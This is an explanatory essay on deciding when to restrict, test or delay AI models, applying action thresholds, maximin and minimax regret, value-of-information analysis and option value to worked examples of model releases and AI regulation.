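Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, conventionally allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. By their calculation, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer drugs.

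An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which the researchers scored at 0.07 on a scale where 1 is death. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with their disease, which they scored using US figures for deaths and disability. They assumed that each drug had an even chance of working, and also counted the harm done during a trial, such as the delay in making a good drug available. They then found the size of trial and the standard for approval that minimized the total expected harm. The results for five of their 25 diseases show how much the standard varies:

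| Disease | Severity score | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Someone dying of pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a useless drug but a great deal to lose if the regulator rejects a good one, so the regulator should accept a higher risk of approving useless drugs when the disease is severe. Similarly, the worse the harm that an AI trial might miss, the more false alarms a regulator should accept.

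The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, which assume that each drug has an even chance of working. If the FDA approved more than a quarter of the useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, companies would have a reason to test less promising ones. Fewer than half of the drugs tested would then work, and the best standard would become stricter. The optimal trials also had more than 1,000 patients in each group, and nearly all had at least a 98% chance of detecting a useful drug. AI researchers cannot currently run uplift trials nearly that large.

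The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial data with prior probabilities, but the first approach it offers for designing Bayesian trials is still to calibrate them to the conventional rate of false positives. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes this with some disappointment.

### Choosing without a defensible probability

For some dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control, experts may be unable to defend any single value of *p*. A range can be enough because, as Manski points out, a doctor doesn't need the exact probability of illness, only whether it is above or below the threshold. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) urges researchers to report the whole range of conclusions that their data and credible assumptions allow, instead of picking one hypothesis because it is simple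 or because a test failed to reject it. If the range for *p* were 15% to 60%, the company's $10 million restriction would be worth its cost anywhere in that range. If it were 5% to 30%, the threshold would fall inside the range and the company would need some other way to choose.

There are two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities. To see how they differ, suppose the company cannot check who its customers are, so it cannot limit access to approved laboratories. It can release the model without a safeguard, add the $1 million filter, or accept a ban that costs $40 million. The table shows the losses in millions of dollars:

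| Choice | Loss if the model is harmless | Loss if it is harmful | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Filter | 1 | 51 | 51 | 11 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That is the ban, which never loses more than $40 million.

*Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best one the company could have made had it known the truth. The difference is the regret. If the model is harmful, the best choice is the ban at $40 million, so the filter's regret is 51 − 40, or $11 million. If the model is harmless, the filter's regret is $1 million. The filter's greatest regret is $11 million, the lowest of the three choices, so a company following this rule would choose the filter.

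Minimizing expected loss requires only a rough estimate of *p*, the probability of harm. Releasing without a safeguard is best if *p* is below 2%, the filter is best from 2% to 78%, and the ban is best above 78%. A company that put *p* at 1% would use no safeguard under this rule, so the three rules can give three different answers to the same problem.

Maximin and minimax regret also depend more on a judgment about probability than they seem to. When the choice is between one safeguard and nothing, maximin supports the safeguard whenever *c* is less than *e* × *L*, as if the harm were certain. Minimax regret supports it whenever *c* is less than half of *e* × *L*, as if the harm were as likely as not. If the company can defend a range of probabilities, maximin uses the top of the range and minimax regret uses the midpoint. For a range of 5% to 30%, these are 30% and 17.5%, and both rules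 favour the $10 million restriction. Whoever sets the range strongly influences the answer.

Each rule has an awkward feature. Maximin would still select the ban if it cost $50 million, giving up $49 million in the harmless case to save $1 million in the harmful one. Under minimax regret, the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. If the company found a way to check its customers, the restriction would become available and rank first, but the filter's greatest regret would rise to $41 million, putting the filter below the ban.

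### Maximin for catastrophic risks

In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) defends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case, for the gravest AI risks. He argues that governments should follow it if a new technology carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. In response to the claim in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions, he points out that governments already act on risks they cannot calculate precisely, including climate change and pandemics. By his account, a majority of AI experts in one survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

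Tokson also argues that such estimates have some basis. A forecaster can divide the danger into steps: people build AI that is more capable than they are, its goals conflict with theirs, and it displaces them. Each step has partial precedents, such as chess programs that beat every human and invasive species that wipe out native ones, and the forecaster can multiply the steps' probabilities. But errors multiply too. Steps estimated at 50%, 40% and 50% give a total of 10%, but if each estimate is twice as high as it should be, the true total is 1.25%.

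Tokson's argument depends on probability more than his appeal to maximin suggests. Deciding whether a risk is "nontrivial" means judging how likely it is. Tokson also concedes that regulation could be wrong if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms it prevents, which is a comparison of expected losses. If the chance of extinction were 10%, expected loss would justify very expensive safeguards without maximin. Maximin makes a practical difference mainly when the probability is tiny or the safeguard is enormously expensive, and it is hardest to defend in those cases. It wasn't needed to justify the California bill Tokson supported, which would have imposed basic safety requirements.

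### The risks of precaution

Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, objects more broadly to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act against a danger before anyone has proved it. He argues that precaution creates dangers too. For example, restricting an AI model's biology features might delay a vaccine. If that delay could kill as many people as an attack, the two choices have equally bad worst cases, and maximin no longer favours the restriction. A principle that forbade any action with a risk of serious harm would forbid both the release and the restriction.

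Kaivanto, drawing on work by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators. Governments phased them out because they were destroying the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times as much as CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also contributed to global warming.

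He replies to the objection by including these dangers in the calculation. If the company's restriction would also do $5 million of harm by slowing medical research, its full cost rises to $15 million and its threshold to 15%. The specialist who put the chance of harm at 14% should then oppose the restriction. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule based only on the product's danger, but it is not a general reason to prefer inaction, because a safeguard may still cost less than the harm it prevents.

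Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, respond that losses from AI failures often grow differently from the cost of preventing them. A failure in an AI system connected to power or water supplies could spread to other systems and multiply the damage, while the cost of an extra safeguard usually adds up over time. If spreading damage raised the possible loss in the company's case from $100 million to $400 million, the threshold for acting would fall from 10% to 2.5%. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators act on interim test results when an AI system is closely connected to others.

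Their argument is persuasive for that kind of system, but it doesn't cover every AI risk. A chatbot that gives bad advice may do harm only in proportion to its use. Precaution can also do harm that multiplies, as it would if a restriction delayed a vaccine while an epidemic was spreading.

### Red, amber and green

The action threshold shows what to do with an estimate once a study is over. Kaivanto's model, published as a working paper at Lancaster University, shows when a regulator should let a study decide at all. It compares the expected cost of a false alarm with the expected cost of a missed harm. Call the first divided by the second *R*. For the company's original $10 million restriction,

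*R* = [(1 − *p*) × 10] / [*p* × 90].

At the threshold of 10%, *R* is 1. For the specialist who began at 20%, *R* was 0.44 before the trial, so missing a harm carried the larger expected loss.

The model treats the result of a study as a score, with higher scores pointing to danger. Scores vary by chance along a bell curve, and the curve for a harmful product sits *d′* standard deviations above the curve for a harmless one. A large *d′* means that the study is good at telling the two apart. The regulator intervenes if the score is above a cutoff, and the cutoff that minimizes expected cost is

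*x\** = ln(*R*) / *d′* + *d′* / 2.

If *R* is very small, the cutoff is so low that the regulator would intervene after practically any result. It should show a red light now, since waiting for the study would not change its decision. If *R* is very large, practically no result would lead it to intervene, and it should show a green light. At intermediate values, the result could lead to either decision, and Kaivanto recommends an amber light, "wait-and-monitor".

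The amber zone is wider when the study is better. With a weak study (*d′* = 0.2) and the tolerance that Kaivanto uses in his illustrations, the zone runs from an *R* of about 0.57 to about 1.75, so the specialist at 0.44 should restrict the model without waiting. With a better study (*d′* = 1), it runs from about 0.04 to 23, and the same specialist should wait for the result and act on it. Weaker evidence therefore strengthens the case for acting immediately to avoid the larger expected loss. If people don't trust the science at all, *d′* is effectively zero for them and the amber zone disappears. Kaivanto expects these people to split between those who want the technology stopped and those who want every restriction removed.

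An amber light does not settle what the default should be, because the model covers only a single decision. Kaivanto suggests a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company tests a product under supervision on a small scale, usually for about six months. The small scale limits the possible loss, which keeps *R* in the amber zone. He thinks this can work for a particular application of AI, such as a medical device, but not for a general-purpose model, whose uses are too varied for anyone to list the loss from every mistake. The action threshold has the same limitation, because a company can calculate one for each danger it has identified, such as help with biological weapons or with hacking, but not for a danger nobody has thought of.

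## What a further study is worth

The company could pay for another study before deciding, and *value-of-information analysis* can estimate how much that study is worth. It compares the decision the company would make now with the decisions it would make after seeing the results. According to *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the main concepts in detail in 1961. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard argued that the value of information depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities. Health economists now use the method to decide which medical trials are worth funding.

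### Knowing for certain

The specialist who puts the chance of harm at 14% favours the restriction because it costs $10 million, less than the $14 million expected loss without it.

Now suppose the company could find out immediately and with certainty whether the model is harmful. There is a 14% chance that it is, in which case the company would impose the restriction and lose $10 million. Otherwise it would release the model freely and lose nothing. Its expected loss would be 0.14 × 10, or $1.4 million. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 1.4, or $8.6 million, which is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI).

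In general, let *a* be an action, θ the uncertain facts, and ℓ(*a*, θ) the loss from taking that action when those are the facts. E means the average over everything θ might be, weighted by probability. Then

EVPI = min<sub>*a*</sub> E[ℓ(*a*, θ)] − E[min<sub>*a*</sub> ℓ(*a*, θ)].

In the first term, the company picks one action without knowing the facts, while in the second it learns the facts and then picks the best action for them. No study can be worth more than the EVPI, so a company considering a $9 million trial could reject it without looking at the design if the EVPI is less than $9 million.

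Perfect information is worth most when the decision is closest. It is worth $9 million at a 10% chance of harm, which is exactly the action threshold, but only $0.9 million at 1%, because the company would release the model anyway and would probably be right. Confusing a 9% chance with a 14% chance costs little, but learning whether the model is harmful can prevent an unnecessary restriction for the company or a large loss for the public.

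Usually a study can settle only some of the uncertain facts. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the value of learning one of them, φ, exactly:

EVPPI(φ) = min<sub>*a*</sub> E[ℓ(*a*, θ)] − E<sub>φ</sub>[min<sub>*a*</sub> E[ℓ(*a*, θ) | φ]].

The vertical bar means "given", so the company chooses its action knowing φ but still uncertain about everything else. Suppose a harmful model is equally likely to do $50 million or $150 million of damage. If the company learned only that the figure was $50 million, its expected loss without the restriction would be $7 million, and it would leave the model unrestricted. If it learned that the figure was $150 million, it would restrict the model and lose $10 million. The average loss is $8.5 million, so learning the size of the damage is worth $1.5 million.

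Learning whether the model is harmful is still worth $8.6 million. Learning the size of the damage as well would not raise that value, because even $50 million of damage would justify the restriction once the company knew the harm was real. The company should therefore spend its research money on testing the model rather than estimating the damage more precisely.

### The value of an imperfect study

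A real study, *X*, can give the wrong answer. Its worth is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI), which the company calculates by averaging over the results it might get:

EVSI(*X*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> E[ℓ(*a*, θ)] − E<sub>*X*</sub>[min<sub>*a*</sub> E[ℓ(*a*, θ) | *X*]].

Suppose a study would raise an alarm for 80% of harmful models and 20% of harmless ones. The calculation has four steps:

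1. The chance of an alarm is 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2, or 28.4%. After an alarm, the probability of harm is 0.112 / 0.284, or 39%, so the company restricts the model and loses $10 million.
2. The chance of no alarm is 71.6%. The probability of harm is then 0.028 / 0.716, or 3.9%, so the company leaves the model unrestricted, with an expected loss of $3.9 million.
3. The average over both results is 0.284 × 10 + 0.716 × 3.9, or about $5.6 million.
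4. Without the study the company would lose $10 million, so the study is worth about $4.4 million.

A weaker study might have 36% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, roughly the figures for the real biology trial if AI doubled the odds of success. An alarm would not change the company's decision to impose the restriction. With no alarm, the probability of harm would fall from 14% to 9.9%, just below the threshold, so the company would lift the restriction, saving $10 million but taking on an expected loss of $9.9 million. Averaged over both results, the study is worth about $0.1 million.

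If the cost of the restriction and the possible damage were both ten times as large, perfect information would be worth $86 million, but this study would be worth only about $1.1 million. A weak study can therefore be worth very little even when the question matters a great deal. Raising this study's power to 80%, with the same rate of false alarms, would make it worth more than 50 times as much. The biology trial would have needed about four times as many participants to reach that power.

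The *expected net benefit of sampling* is a study's EVSI minus its price. If each study cost $1.9 million, as the biology trial did, the better one would have a net benefit of about $2.5 million and the weak one a net loss of $1.8 million.

The weak study is worth more to the other specialist, who puts the chance of harm at 9% and would currently leave the model unrestricted:

| Information | Value if the chance of harm is 14% | Value if it is 9% |
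|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | $8.6 million | $8.1 million |
| Study with 80% power and 20% false alarms | $4.4 million | $4.7 million |
| Study with 36% power and 5% false alarms | $0.1 million | $2.5 million |

When a study with few false alarms raises an alarm, that is strong evidence of harm, and this specialist would change course because of it. The specialist at 14% would change course only if the study raised no alarm, which is weak evidence of safety when the study misses nearly two-thirds of harmful models.

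The 5% limit on false alarms also wastes much of the weak study's potential value. If its results vary along a bell curve, as in Kaivanto's model, the company can instead choose the cutoff that suits its costs. The best cutoff would falsely flag 36% of harmless models but detect 83% of harmful ones. The same study would then be worth about $3.3 million to the specialist at 14%, well above its price. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a medical trial may be worth its cost even if researchers would conventionally dismiss it as "underpowered".

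### The cost of delay

These values apply to a study whose results arrive immediately. Suppose instead that the company will sell its model for a year, that losses build up evenly, and that the company can add or lift the restriction at any time. An eight-week study can then improve the decision only for the remaining 44 weeks, and the default determines whether the restriction is in place during the first eight.

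The table shows what each study is worth to the specialist at 14%, before subtracting the study's price, compared with restricting the model for the whole year. Holding the model back completely costs $40 million a year, the same as the ban considered earlier.

| During the eight weeks | Better study | Weak study |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction is on | $3.7 million | $0.1 million |
| There is no restriction | $3.1 million | −$0.5 million |
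| The company holds the model back | −$0.9 million | −$4.5 million |

Waiting for a study can be the wrong choice even when the study is good. If the company keeps the restriction on while it waits, delay reduces the study's value but never makes it negative, because the company would have done that anyway. With no restriction, the loss from delay exceeds the value of the better study after about six months, and of the weak one after about nine days. If the company holds the model back, even the better study is worth waiting for only if it finishes within about 46 days.

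*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) includes the cost of delay in formal value-of-information analysis. It compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. The quick test took one year, cost $5,000 and narrowed the uncertainty about toxicity to a factor of 10,000. The thorough test took five years, cost $5 million and narrowed it to a factor of 100. For a regulator who weighed health benefits against the cost of controls and initially knew little about the chemical, the quick test was worth about $7 billion. The thorough test was worth minus $2.3 billion, because people would go unprotected during the five-year wait. When the regulator knew more at the start and had less reason to act immediately, the thorough test was worth having too.

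Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator who acts only when at least 95% sure that the risk exceeds a fixed target. For this regulator, delay never outweighed the benefit of a test, and the thorough test was worth about $23 billion. But the regulator would have left people unprotected without a test, so waiting for one added no harm. Much of the test's apparent value came from the rule that prevented earlier action. Likewise, if nobody could restrict the company's model until a study raised an alarm, the loss without a study would be $14 million instead of $10 million, and the better study would appear to be worth $8.4 million instead of $4.4 million.

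*EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) used the framework to compare a five-day animal test with the traditional two-year rodent study. The shorter test was the better choice in most scenarios, according to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*. *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern* (Simon, Ryman and Becker) went further and favoured a general exposure limit that regulators can apply to a chemical without testing it. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, collaborated on that work. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but a method that counts the harm from delay will favour less testing unless the analyst also gives enough weight to the harm from mistakes.

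### Studies that cannot change anything

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that information has value only if it might change the decision. The better study could change the company's decision only if the probability of harm before the study is between about 3% and 31%. Below that range, the company should release the model freely even after an alarm, and above it, the company should restrict the model even without one. In those cases the study has no value for this decision, though it may still be good science.

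A study is also worth nothing for the decision if nobody with authority will act on it. An outside evaluator might prove that a model is dangerous after the company has committed to releasing it and before any regulator has the power to intervene. The finding might still influence a later law or another company's decision, but the analyst then has to include that law or decision in the calculation. If there were only a 50% chance that someone would act on the result, the better study would be worth half as much, about $2.2 million. Whoever commissions a study can raise its value with little effort by deciding beforehand who will act on each result.

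### Applications to AI so far

Few people have published value-of-information analyses of AI safety tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved the question of how to weigh competing aims in a release decision when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

The closest work is by Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Kaur calculates how strong a clean result, with no harmful answers at all, must be to justify release. Let *K* be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and let *O* be the odds that the model is unsafe before the test. A clean result justifies release if its likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) is no higher than

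τ = 1 / (*K* × *O*).

With *K* at 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%, the developer needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs about 92,000. The eight sets of test prompts that Kaur examined contain at most 2,100, so they can be large enough to detect common failures but are far too small for rare ones.

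The company needs fewer tests. Missing a harm costs it nine times as much as a false alarm ($90 million against $10 million), and a 14% prior probability means odds of about 0.16, so τ is about 0.68. At the 1% rate, 76 clean prompts would be enough. The number of tests a company needs thus depends heavily on its costs and its prior, as well as the harm it is looking for.

Kaur also shows why a better test can be more useful than a larger one. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and Kaur acknowledges that the rate against safe models is especially hard to measure. A developer can use the formula to work out how much evidence would justify release, but not whether obtaining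 that evidence is worth the expense.

Other AI researchers use "value of information" differently, to mean how much an answer would change a forecast. In a 2022–2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop 75 questions about future events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores AI-written questions by how far the answers move the odds on prediction markets.

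Both projects measure how much people's beliefs change, not how much their decisions improve. If the probability that the company's model is harmful rose from 50% to 90%, beliefs would change a lot, but the company should restrict the model either way. A fall from 12% to 8% is much smaller but would reverse the decision. The questions that rank highly in these projects may therefore be good ones for forecasters to discuss but not the ones a company should pay to answer.

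*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) designs its measurements around the decision whether to deploy a team of people and AI agents. It requires the team to outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. In all six of its medical settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it, but never better than the AI alone. A study that compared only clinicians with and without AI would have supported deploying a team that did no better than the AI alone.

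### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is that the answer depends on a prior probability that someone may have largely made up. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) brought together 22 experts and forecasters to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. If two specialists disagreed that much about the company's model, perfect information would be worth $8 million by the first specialist's estimate and about $0.1 million by the second's. The better study would be worth $2.8 million by the first estimate and nothing by the second.

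Defenders of the method reply that *sensitivity analysis* (repeating the calculation with different inputs) shows which disagreements matter. Two specialists who put the chance of harm at 9% and 14% would both pay more than $4 million for the better study, so they can agree to run it despite disagreeing about the probability. Hagiwara (2023) did this kind of analysis for toxicity testing in *Case Study Results*, varying inputs such as the cost of controls, the size of the exposed population and the level of risk the regulator would accept.

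*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) does something similar for AI releases, using a game between attackers and defenders. In that game, giving defenders early access to a new model was the best choice across the whole range of costs examined. If that result is right, measuring those costs more precisely would not change the choice, although it might change how long the early access should last.

This is a good reply when the experts' ranges are fairly narrow. It doesn't resolve a disagreement between 20% and 0.12%, but it does show that the two sides disagree about whether the study is worth running. Analysts also need to vary inputs together. Jackson and colleagues warn in their guide that changing one at a time can make an input look unimportant even when better information about it would be valuable.

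The losses may have no agreed unit either. Health economists can compare very different treatments partly because health services put a price on health. NICE, which advises the health service in England, uses a figure of about £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in full health. Nobody has agreed on a similar price for the harms people fear from AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that setting a limit on acceptable risk involves contested judgments about the value of human lives and future generations.

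Those judgments can change the value of a study, and a higher estimate of the damage can make the study worth less. If people valued the possible damage from the company's model at $200 million instead of $100 million, the better study would be worth $1.6 million instead of $4.4 million. At $400 million it would be worth nothing. Even the 3.9% chance of harm that remained after a clean result would justify the restriction, so the company would already know enough to act.

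Sensitivity analysis helps less with dangers that nobody has put into the calculation. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people have not yet imagined many of the harms that advanced AI might cause, so nobody can list all the relevant events. Bengio and colleagues report that existing tests also miss risks from using general-purpose AI in new areas and for new tasks. A company that funded only the studies with the highest calculated value would keep investigating the dangers it already knew about. It could set aside part of its budget for open-ended testing, but the formulas would give little guidance on how much.

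Results that go out of date are easier to include in the calculation. Dymock and colleagues give the example of a trial comparing two ways of protecting Australian babies from RSV, a respiratory virus. The first stage would cost about A$3 million and have an expected net benefit of about A$121 million, because the choice between the two affects 300,000 births a year and is assumed to stand for 15 years. After each stage, the researchers would recalculate and continue only if the next group of participants was worth the expense. One simulated trial stopped after the first stage because even perfect information would no longer have been worth the cost and delay of getting it.

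An AI company has much less time to benefit from a study. If it replaced its model after six months instead of a year, the better study would take up eight of those 26 weeks. Even if the company kept the restriction in place during the study, the study would be worth about $1.5 million, less than its $1.9 million price. It could still be worthwhile if the results also helped the company decide about its next model, or if other companies used them.

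The short life of a model also affects which improvements in testing are most valuable. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compares chemical tests that differ fivefold in price, speed or precision. When the regulator plans over a short period, making a test five times faster brings many times the benefit of making it five times cheaper. An AI company that expects to replace its model within months has a similar reason to pay for tests it can prepare in advance and run in days.

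## What waiting preserves and what it gives up

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until the people making it know more. Some evidence about a company's model arrives without anyone commissioning a study, as other companies release similar models and people find out what those models can do. Waiting for this evidence makes sense only if the company could still act on it.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea to environmental economics in 1974. A government cannot get a forest back after clearing it, so preserving the forest this year keeps both choices open for next year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a similar theory for business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory cannot recover the money if the price of its product falls, so it may do better to wait to see where the price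 goes, even if the factory looks profitable today.

### Publishing now or next year

Suppose a company already sells access to a model that runs on its own servers and is considering publishing the weights. Publication would be worth $10 million a year to users over the next two years. There is a 20% chance that the model is harmful, in which case attackers with the weights would do $40 million of damage a year. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Whether or not it publishes now, the company will know by next year if the model is harmful.

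Publishing now has an expected net benefit of 10 − 0.2 × 40, or $2 million a year, which comes to $3.8 million over both years. Because this is above zero, publication would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the company waits a year, it can publish only if the model turns out to be harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.9, or $7.2 million. Waiting is better by $3.4 million, even though it gives up the first year's benefits.

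This result holds only if publication is irreversible and the company would learn more by waiting. If the company could recall the weights, it should publish now and withdraw them if the model proved harmful, for a total of $9.2 million. If it would know no more next year than it does today, waiting would be worth only $1.8 million, and the company should again publish now. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, also states that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

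Economists have measured option value in different ways. Arrow and Fisher's measure compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, which gives $5.4 million here. Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares waiting with the best choice the company could commit to today, which gives $3.4 million. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two are formally equivalent, but here they differ by the $2 million of first-year benefits that waiting gives up. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to wait.

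There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend another year learning about the improvements was worth, on average, more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvements themselves. A company or regulator should therefore not assume that option value will outweigh everything else.

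### Postponing the law or postponing the release

Opponents of AI regulation use the same theory to argue for delaying laws. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "real option", the finance term for a right, but not an obligation, to act later. They can regulate now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents already bear on it.

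The arithmetic can support this position too. Suppose a law would make companies keep their models on their own servers and monitor how people use them. The monitoring would cost an unrecoverable $12 million to set up. As before, there is a 20% chance of harm worth $40 million a year, and the law would prevent all of it. Passing the law now has an expected net benefit of $3.2 million. Waiting a year, and passing it only if the model proves harmful, is worth about $5 million, even though the public bears an expected $8 million of damage in the meantime.

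Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If a company publishes the weights during that year, a law passed next year will prevent nothing, so waiting is worthless. Acting now is also better if the law's cost is an annual expense that stops when the legislature repeals it. If that expense is $6.3 million a year, which comes to the same total cost over two years, acting now is worth about $7.7 million and waiting about $6.1 million.

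Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that a power station cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its exhaust, which is a reason to postpone requiring it, but that some pollution stays in the atmosphere for decades, which is a reason to require it sooner. In Pindyck's basic model, the policy is permanent and none of its cost can be recovered. If the harm done by each unit of pollution has no trend but an annual volatility of 20%, and the interest rate is 4%, the government should wait until that harm is twice as large as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. With volatility of 40%, it should wait until the harm is 3.7 times as large.

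The economist Charles Sims writes that in environmental policy, unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. This gives Rinehart some support, but how much depends on the rule. A requirement to test a model mostly uses staff time, which a company can redirect if the requirement ends. Money spent rebuilding data centres would be much harder to recover, like the money spent on the power station's equipment.

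Laws also persist for political reasons. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it burdens new competitors. Lecture notes titled *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* suggest that constitutions make laws hard to change partly to correct for politicians who ignore the value of waiting. But the same obstacles make a bad law harder to repeal, which gives legislators a reason to include an expiry date.

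Releases vary just as much in how easily they can be undone. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers within hours, but this does not repair damage already done, and customers who have reorganized their work around the model may find it hard to give up. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible case, because anyone can copy them and run the model without the company's knowledge. Delaying publication by six months is far easier to undo than publication itself. Rinehart's case for waiting is much stronger for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor tax advice, where a detailed statute could easily outlast the product.

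### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for waiting

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Considering option value partly addresses this problem, because it leads people to look for choices that will still be easy to correct later.

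The policy writer Dean Ball thinks the dilemma is less severe for AI than advocates of early regulation fear. He wrote Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* while California was considering SB 1047, the bill that Tokson supported. Ball argues that legislators should wait for clearer evidence of catastrophic risk, which would help them write a better law. The evidence might also prompt action by the federal government, which he considers better suited to the task than a state. He adds that acting on speculation would set a bad precedent for other promising technologies.

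Ball argues that anyone who thinks waiting would be too late has to believe three things:

1. Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause catastrophic harm, such as $500 million of damage.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled, because developers publish them or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Governments will do nothing while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

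Ball finds the first the most believable, and computer security has since provided some evidence for it. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's July 2026 model never broke into the hardened network, but models the institute tested within the next four months succeeded in every completed run. The second depends heavily on developers keeping their best models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. Monitoring by competitors would not help if a company such as Meta published a model with catastrophic abilities, though Ball expects that such companies would not knowingly do so.

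Ball points out that the US government took sweeping control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic, and that it could take over AI companies' computers under the Defense Production Act. The government can certainly move quickly once it feels threatened, but in the pandemic it did so after the virus had begun to spread. A similar delay would do great harm if a model's weights had already been published.

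Ball's argument also demands too much of its opponents by requiring them to be confident of all three claims. They only need to think that the probability that all three are true is above the action threshold. If each claim had a 50% chance of being true and the claims were independent, that probability would be 12.5%, enough to justify the company's original $10 million restriction. Assuming independence probably understates the danger, since governments have less time to respond if abilities jump suddenly. Ball accepts that radically new abilities in the near future might require a new kind of policy.

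### Learning as time passes

Economists have modeled how quickly society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many damaging uses, which the model calls a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back.

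The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, the average wait is 20 years, which means about a 5% chance each year. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that there won't be one, so the 20% falls to about 13% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. A disaster would leave half of the sectors using the technology trapped. A sector that adopts at the start therefore has a 0.5% chance (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of being trapped by a disaster in the first year. It should adopt when its immediate gain exceeds that probability multiplied by the lasting loss.

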